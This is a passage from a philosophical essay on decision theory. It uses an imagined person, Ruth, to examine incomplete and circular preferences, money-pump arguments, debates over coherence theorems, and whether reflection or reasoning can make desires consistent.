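| Law | 6 | 3 |
| Teaching music | 5 | 6 |
| Playing music | 3 | 8 |
| Call centre | 1 | 1 |

Both functions rank the better-paid legal job above the original one and the call centre last. They rank law and playing music differently, even with the extra £1,000 for law. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

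The set also predicts some preferences that aren't obvious. A coin toss between law and playing music has an expected utility of 4.5 by u and 5.5 by v. Teaching music is higher on both, at 5 and 6, so Ruth should prefer teaching to the coin toss, even though she ranks it neither above nor below either career in the toss.

The philosopher Caspar Hare offers a harder case. Suppose a small bonus would add 1 to both numbers for any career. One plan gives Ruth law with the bonus if a coin lands heads and playing music with the bonus if it lands tails. The other gives her playing music if it lands heads and law if it lands tails, without the bonus. However the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two plans would give her. Yet the first plan gets 5.5 and 6.5 while the second gets 4.5 and 5.5, so the first scores higher on both functions. Hare agrees that she should take the bonus.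 The axioms give the same answer because under them only the overall chances of each prize matter, and both plans offer an even chance of law or music.

If we add u and v, playing music beats law by 11 to 9, but if we count u twice, law wins by 15 to 14. Both sums agree with every preference Ruth has, so the weighted-sum view is right that such a sum can fit her preferences. Both are also functions of the kind Aumann was looking for, and Dubra and colleagues prove that such a function exists by adding up functions from the set in this way. But many other weighted sums fit her preferences too. A defender who says that one of them is her real utility function would have to find something about Ruth that makes its weights the right ones.

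### Which conflicts fit in one function

A single utility function can represent any conflict that Ruth always settles the same way, provided her choices between risky versions of it also satisfy the axioms. This includes conflicts involving some desires that seem too important to weigh against others. Suppose she thinks no amount of cake could make up for leaving a child hungry. Let a fed child count for 1,000,000 and n cakes for 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. One cake is then worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, and no number of cakes is worth as much as 1, so the child always comes first. But for one cake, she would accept any risk to the child's meal smaller than one in two million. If she would accept no risk at all, she resembles the person who put a grandmother before the world's chickens. She then needs two functions in a fixed order, with the second only breaking ties in the first. *Coordinate-Free Utility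 Theory* (Aryal, 2025) shows that a set of continuous functions that must all agree can't represent a ranking of this kind.

A set of functions that must all agree can't represent circular preferences either. If every function puts A at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C at least as high as A, then every function gives all three the same number, which would mean Ruth is indifferent among them. Aryal builds a set of functions from a person's preferences and has to remove any circles to do so. If Ruth prefers the university that wins on two criteria out of three, an accurate description has to include the three rankings and the rule for counting them. If she changes her mind between Monday and Friday, it has to include the dates. These descriptions and the theories behind them are consistent, but none of them gives each option a single number that matches Ruth's preferences.

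The disadvantage of using a set of functions is that it predicts less. It doesn't determine whether Ruth will take the legal job or the musical one. It shows only that neither choice would go against her preferences. She will have to take one, and her choice won't reveal whether she preferred that job, was indifferent between the two or had no ranking of them.

Small changes in salary can help to distinguish these cases. If Ruth were indifferent, any pay rise for lawyers would make her prefer law, and any pay cut would make her prefer playing music. Suppose instead that the two functions in the table are right, and that each £1,000 adds 1 to both numbers. She then prefers law only once its salary rises by £5,000, and music only once it falls by £3,000. Within that £8,000 range, she has no preference. Changing moods could produce a similar range, with Ruth sometimes preferring law and sometimes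 music, so an experimenter would also have to ask whether she had any preference at the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, as evidence that some people have incomplete preferences.

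## Whether reason requires consistent desires

Suppose Ruth does have circular preferences among universities and no preference between law and music. Someone could still say that a utility function describes what she really wants, meaning what she would want once she had put her desires in order. That assumes that reason requires her to put them in order, and that there is one right way to do so. The best-known argument for the first assumption is that people with disorderly preferences can lose money and get nothing in return.

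### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts:

- A: full professor, $5,000 a year
- B: associate professor, $5,500 a year
- C: assistant professor, $6,000 a year

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title is worth losing $500. But they prefer C to A, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to them than A's better title. They start with A, and a corrupt dean charges $20 for each change. As with the fruit swaps described earlier, they pay to switch from A to C, then to B and then back to A, losing $60 in total.

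An academic who knew what was coming could avoid this. They would see that if they accepted the second offer, they would also pay to get A back at the third, and end up with A and $60 poorer. They would rather keep C, having paid $20, so they refuse the second offer. They have paid for something they wanted, and the dean has not exploited them.

Gustafsson therefore changes the offers, and the dean now explains all of them beforehand. The academic again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the meeting:

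1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free.
3. Swap A for C, free.

At the third offer, the academic would take C because they prefer it to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with C, and since they prefer B to C, they would accept the second offer and get B. This means that refusing the first offer would leave them with B. They prefer A to B even after paying $20, so they pay. Yet they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

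This time foresight causes the loss. Gustafsson adds earlier offers to get a version in which the victim pays over $1 million, provided that small payments don't change their preferences. He thinks it doesn't matter that hardly anyone will meet such a dean, because whether people are rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet.

Allais's choices can lead to a similar loss. Suppose Ruth prefers 1 million for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million, but prefers a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. She holds a ticket with an 11 per cent chance of reaching a second round, where she would have a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. If she gets there, someone will offer to swap that chance for 1 million for certain, and she knows she will accept. In effect, her ticket gives her an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, which she likes less than the 10 per cent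 chance of 5 million she would have without the swap. So she will pay a little now for a ticket that rules out the swap, even though she could refuse it for free when it is offered.

This payment may not be foolish. On Monday, Ruth might also pay the restaurant to keep Friday's dessert trolley away, and many people would call that prudent. Her preference about the cake changes during the week, whereas her preferences among the gambles stay the same, but in both cases she pays to stop herself from making a choice she can foresee.

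### Refusing, planning and minding

The academic could keep A by refusing every offer, but they would then have to turn down C at the third offer, when only contracts A and C are left and they prefer C. Refusing on principle to pay for anything doesn't help much either. Gustafsson argues that someone who prefers A to B must be willing to give up something, however little, to get A instead of B.

The academic might instead plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson objects to each way it might work. If the academic still prefers C when the third offer comes, keeping to the plan means doing what they think is worse, all things considered. If making the plan changes their preferences so they no longer want C, they have escaped by giving up their circular preferences, as the argument said they should. If making the plan leaves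 them unable to accept, they have an extra option that wasn't in the original story, and we can imagine a version in which that option costs too much to be worth taking.

The first objection, which is the important one, assumes that only what lies ahead should affect a choice, so the academic's earlier resolution is irrelevant at the third offer. Gustafsson accepts that the plan made sense when the academic adopted it, but thinks the academic's reason for it has gone by the time they would rather break it. Defenders of resolute choice can answer that people who keep their resolutions leave the dean's office with more money. I find neither side's premise more obvious, and we can't tell from the circle which is right.

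A more natural reply is that people mind paying for something they could have had free. The academic might prefer A minus $20 to B in most circumstances, but not when they could have had A for nothing. They would then refuse the first offer and end up with B. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to mind such a payment for its own sake. The academic already knows that they won't keep A for free, so they should treat that chance as lost and compare the remaining options.

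To make this answer work, Gustafsson adopts a version of Broome's rule that outcomes count as different only if reason permits a preference between them. His argument therefore depends on a judgement about which differences it is reasonable to care about, as well as on consistency. If Ruth hates being fleeced, a description of her desires has to include that, even if Gustafsson is right that she shouldn't hate it.

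### Whose loss it is

From the academic's point of view, it isn't even clear that the dean's first scheme left them worse off. Each $20 bought a contract they preferred to the one they had. Written out in full, their preferences are

A less $60 ≻ B less $40 ≻ C less $20 ≻ A ≻ A less $60.

An observer who says the academic lost $60 for nothing is relying only on the last of the four preferences. The other three, taken in turn, justify spending that $60. As with the ornaments, giving up any one of the four would break the circle, so the academic could even stop minding the loss of $60. Hardly anyone would choose that, but only because most people care more steadily about money than about job titles.

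A single conflict can also spread to other preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They could trade $2 for an apple and the apple for $1 without ever accepting something they think worse. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to them, it is worth both one apple and two. Chains of such exchanges imply that any amount of money is as good as any other. One critic of money-pump arguments has observed that such a person has no more reason to become consistent than to become less consistent, since everything is worth the same to them.

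Real people don't draw that conclusion. They still prefer $2 to $1, and when they notice the inconsistency, they usually correct one of the prices they put on the apple. Evidently they trust some of their preferences more than others. To predict how they would make their desires consistent, we would need to know which ones they trust more, and we can't learn that from the inconsistency itself.

### Losing money through a gap

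Gaps in preferences can cause losses too, though less reliably. Suppose Ruth has an offer from a law firm. She can swap it for a job playing music, and can then swap the music job for the same legal job at £1,000 a year less. As in the small-improvement argument, she may have no preference between the music job and either version of the legal job. She could then make both swaps without acting against any preference and end up £1,000 a year worse off, though nothing forces her to make both.

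The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that would protect her, under which she never takes an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she has turned down law for music, she won't then take law at lower pay.

The rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as she foresees her choices and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she turned down X and can now have Y or Z. If she looked ahead, she wouldn't have turned down X unless at least one of the two was no worse than X. Now suppose the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X, leaving her with Z, but she prefers Y to Z. Then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so she wouldn't have turned down X.

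Gustafsson has a stronger scheme for people with gaps. Ruth again starts with the legal job, accepting any offer ends the dealing, and she knows the offers in advance:

1. Keep law, at £1,000 less.
2. Keep law, at £2,000 less.
3. Swap law for music.
4. Swap law for music, at £1,000 less.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she has no preference between law and the lower-paid music job. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the lower-paid music job, which is worse than what the third offers, and can't lead to anything she likes better. So she should accept the third offer. That makes the second offer a choice between law at £2,000 less and music, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her £2,000 and can't lead to anything she prefers to law at £1,000 less. So she accepts the first offer and pays £1,000 for a job she already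 had.

Thornley's rule blocks this. If Ruth refuses the first offer, she won't take the second, which is worse. If she refuses music at the third, she won't take music at lower pay at the fourth. She knows this at the start, so she can refuse the first offer without risk and finish with law or music at full pay.

Gustafsson replied to Thornley that Ruth would have no reason to follow the rule at the fourth offer, because the better-paid music job has gone by then and it shouldn't matter that she once turned it down. Thornley was willing to grant this because he was writing about advanced AI systems and needed to show only that they might follow such a rule. The concession matters less for Ruth than it seems to, because if she can rationally choose either job at the fourth offer, she can rationally choose law. She may also know that she will. By Gustafsson's argument, she should then pay £1,000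 to guard against something she isn't going to do. Gustafsson acknowledges that this looks puzzling, but holds that what she will later do can't affect whether refusing the first offer is rational.

This dispute matters because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, the stronger forms of independence, and continuity all rely on completeness. Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump against people who violate continuity. A person who puts a grandmother before all the world's chickens would pay a fixed sum to remove any risk to her, however small, so an exploiter could collect the money in return for almost nothing.

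### The quarrel over coherence theorems

Writers on AI often claim that theorems prove that anyone who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another by their own standards. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none establishes it. The closest is the complete class theorem, which shows that a policy maximises expected utility, for some set of probabilities, exactly when no other policy does at least as well in every situation and better in some. But this theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

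One critic responded with a short theorem about an agent that puts a price, positive or negative, on every switch from one state of the world to another. The theorem assumes that no series of switches that returns to its starting point has a total price above zero. If the agent would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must then demand payment to go from Z back to X, since otherwise the three prices would add up to more than zero. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. The critic agreed that the theorem assumes complete preferences by giving the agent a price for every switch. Other critics complained that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously about coherence, but that disagreement is only about what to call "coherence".

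John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also write about AI, gave a different reason to expect gaps to close. They think a person with gaps can gain by committing to a fuller ranking in advance. Suppose a coin toss gives Ruth either law or music, and she then gets at most one offer. If she has law, there is an even chance that someone will offer her music for it. If she has music, someone is certain to offer her the law job with £1,000 more pay. She could swap only for jobs she prefers, which means refusing everything. Or she could commit to swapping law for music whenever she can, and toss a second coin beforehand to decide whether to swap music for the better-paid law job.

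| Ruth's policy | Law | Music | Law at £1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap only for jobs she prefers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Commit in advance | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The commitment replaces a 25 per cent chance of law with a 25 per cent chance of law at better pay, and leaves the chance of music unchanged. She also behaves now as if she had a complete ranking of the three jobs, with music above law and the second coin determining whether the better-paid legal job comes first or second.

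Thornley objects that the Ruth who refuses every offer is oddly short-sighted. If she knew that she could swap law for music and then music for better-paid law, she could make the first swap with the second in mind, and her preferences could stay incomplete. If she thought the second offer was only possible, she could compare law with the gamble of swapping it for music. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends this view with several theorems and argues, against Wentworth and Lorell, that gaps in an agent's preferences don't make it play strategies that are plainly worse than others. Thornley accepts that following his rule would slowly make Ruth act as if her preferences were complete, because each job she turned down would rule out others, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

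Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right, their argument is poor evidence of a hidden utility function. Ruth's ranking of music and the better-paid legal job depends on how a coin lands, so she can't have had that ranking all along.

Some philosophers defend gaps without relying on a rule like Thornley's. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, starts with a person who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari, and argues that someone with such preferences can still choose rationally over a series of decisions. This defence requires a more complicated connection between what a person prefers and what reason permits. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds another puzzle in how people with gaps should choose under uncertainty, develops a new theory of such choices in response, and asks whether the puzzle shows that reason requires complete preferences.

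### Whether Ruth could reason her way there

Suppose reason does require Ruth to have complete and transitive preferences. Broome has asked whether people can come to satisfy requirements like this by reasoning. He thinks of reasoning as a conscious process in which a person calls to mind some of her beliefs, preferences or intentions and forms a new one because it seems to follow.

*A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2019) formalizes Broome's account of reasoning. In the model, reasoning can bring a person to satisfy requirements of the form "if you have these attitudes, have that one too", such as transitivity. If Ruth prefers university B to C and C to A, and has never compared A with B, she can come to prefer B to A by reasoning.

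But reasoning of this kind only adds attitudes, so it can't remove a circle of preferences. It can even make one worse. If Ruth prefers university A to B, B to C and C to A, reasoning by transitivity leads her to prefer A to C, B to A and C to B as well, so that she prefers each university to each of the others.

Completeness is also hard to achieve through reasoning. If Ruth has no preference between A and B, she could fill the gap by adopting a rule to prefer A to B whenever the question arises. But if she already prefers B to C and C to A, the rule makes her preferences circular. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with minor exceptions, no set of reasoning rules can guarantee completeness without sometimes turning consistent attitudes into inconsistent ones. They doubt that Ruth is at fault if nothing she believes or prefers leads her to a view about A and B.

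Ruth can still conclude that she ought to stop preferring C to A, but that gives her a new belief without changing the preference. Dietrich and colleagues suggest several ways the preference might then fade. She may lose her grounds for it, it may lapse because nothing renews it, or a view she has consciously formed may displace it. None of these is reasoning in Broome's sense. They also note that the difficulty disappears if we accept that reasoning can remove attitudes directly. I think we should, since people do talk themselves out of things. But Ruth then has to choose which of the three preferences to remove, and the model doesn't determine which one.

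### Criticising the desires themselves

Perhaps reason can criticise particular desires as well as the way they fit together. The Humean view denies this, but Michael Smith defended it in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thought a desire for something for its own sake was open to criticism if it was not suitably general or did not belong to the most coherent and unified set of desires the person could have. He also drew on Bernard Williams's suggestion that people are open to criticism if they lack a desire they would have if they vividly imagined its object.

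Smith also claimed, more boldly, that everyone whose beliefs and desires survived all such criticism would end up with the same desires. If so, the question of what Ruth would want after putting her desires in order would have a good answer, and that answer would not depend on the desires she started with.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concludes that this argument failed. People can want very different things without any lack of generality, coherence or unity. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each use reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until these fit together. Each considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good, and Shcanlon ends up with a morality of duties. To say that one of them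 started from bad premises, we would have to know what is worth wanting, which is what their reasoning was supposed to discover. In 1994, Smith had blamed such failures to agree on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't say what counted as either without assuming what is worth wanting.

Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent. Some agents are better than others at doing what they have reason to do, just as some parasites are better than others at living off a host. The best agents would do so reliably, whatever their circumstances. But other people and an agent's own later desires can get in the way. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and would want to avoid interfering with anyone's efforts to do so, including those of their own future selves. An agent who lacked these desires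 would be open to criticism.

In the case of Ruth's cake, on Smith's view, Ruth has a reason on Monday not to thwart what she wants on Friday, unless satisfying that desire would thwart what she wants on Sunday. But Smith says the argument leaves the weights of these reasons extremely vague, and he puts off showing that his picture of an ideal agent is the best one. Ruth might also accept that a better agent would have these desires and still ask why she must want to be a better agent.

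Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't constrain most of Ruth's desires. Smith now holds that desires outside morality are arbitrary, and he no longer sees this as a defect, because it lets people decide how they want to live. So reason might require Ruth not to sabotage other people's careers, but it wouldn't determine whether she should play music.

### Where reflection ends up

Unless reflection leads to the same conclusion from every starting point, its result can depend on which case a person considers first. Suppose Ruth thinks she should steal bread for a starving child, but also that she shouldn't empty a stranger's savings account to feed starving children abroad. She wants a general principle and sees no important difference between the cases. If she starts with the bread, she may conclude that need comes before property and change her mind about the savings. If she starts with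 the savings, she may conclude that property comes before need and decide not to steal the bread. Both principles are equally general, and each fits the judgements she ends up with.

The same can happen with her circular preferences among universities. Suppose she goes through the pairs one at a time and keeps each preference unless it conflicts with those she has already settled.

| Order in which she settles the pairs | Preference she gives up | Final ranking |
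|---|---|---|
| A and B, B and C, C and A | C over A | A, B, C |
| B and C, C and A, A and B | A over B | B, C, A |
| C and A, A and B, B and C | B over C | C, A, B |

Each ranking has a utility function and puts a different university first. Ruth might endorse whichever ranking she reached and feel that she had worked out what she wanted. The same may be true of the people who corrected their circular preferences in the experiments on revising choices.

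Ruth could avoid the problem by looking at all three preferences together and giving up the weakest. If she would pay £400 to have A instead of B, £400 to have B instead of C, and only £100 to have C instead of A, she would drop the last one, whatever order she considered them in. This is a sensible rule, but it is a further one, and she might reasonably follow another, such as trusting whichever preference she formed with the most information. If the three are equally strong, the rule doesn't determine which to drop. Reflection may also fail to remove an inconsistency, as it did for the forum participant who had defended violations of the axioms for years.

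If every sensible way of thinking it over led Ruth to the same ranking, we could fairly say that she had that ranking all along. Some of her preferences, such as putting prunes below fruit and cake, would probably pass this test wherever she started. Her preference between law and music might not. She could settle on music because she happened to go to a concert the week before she visited the law firm, and never regret it. If she had visited the law firm first, she might have become an equally contented lawyer.
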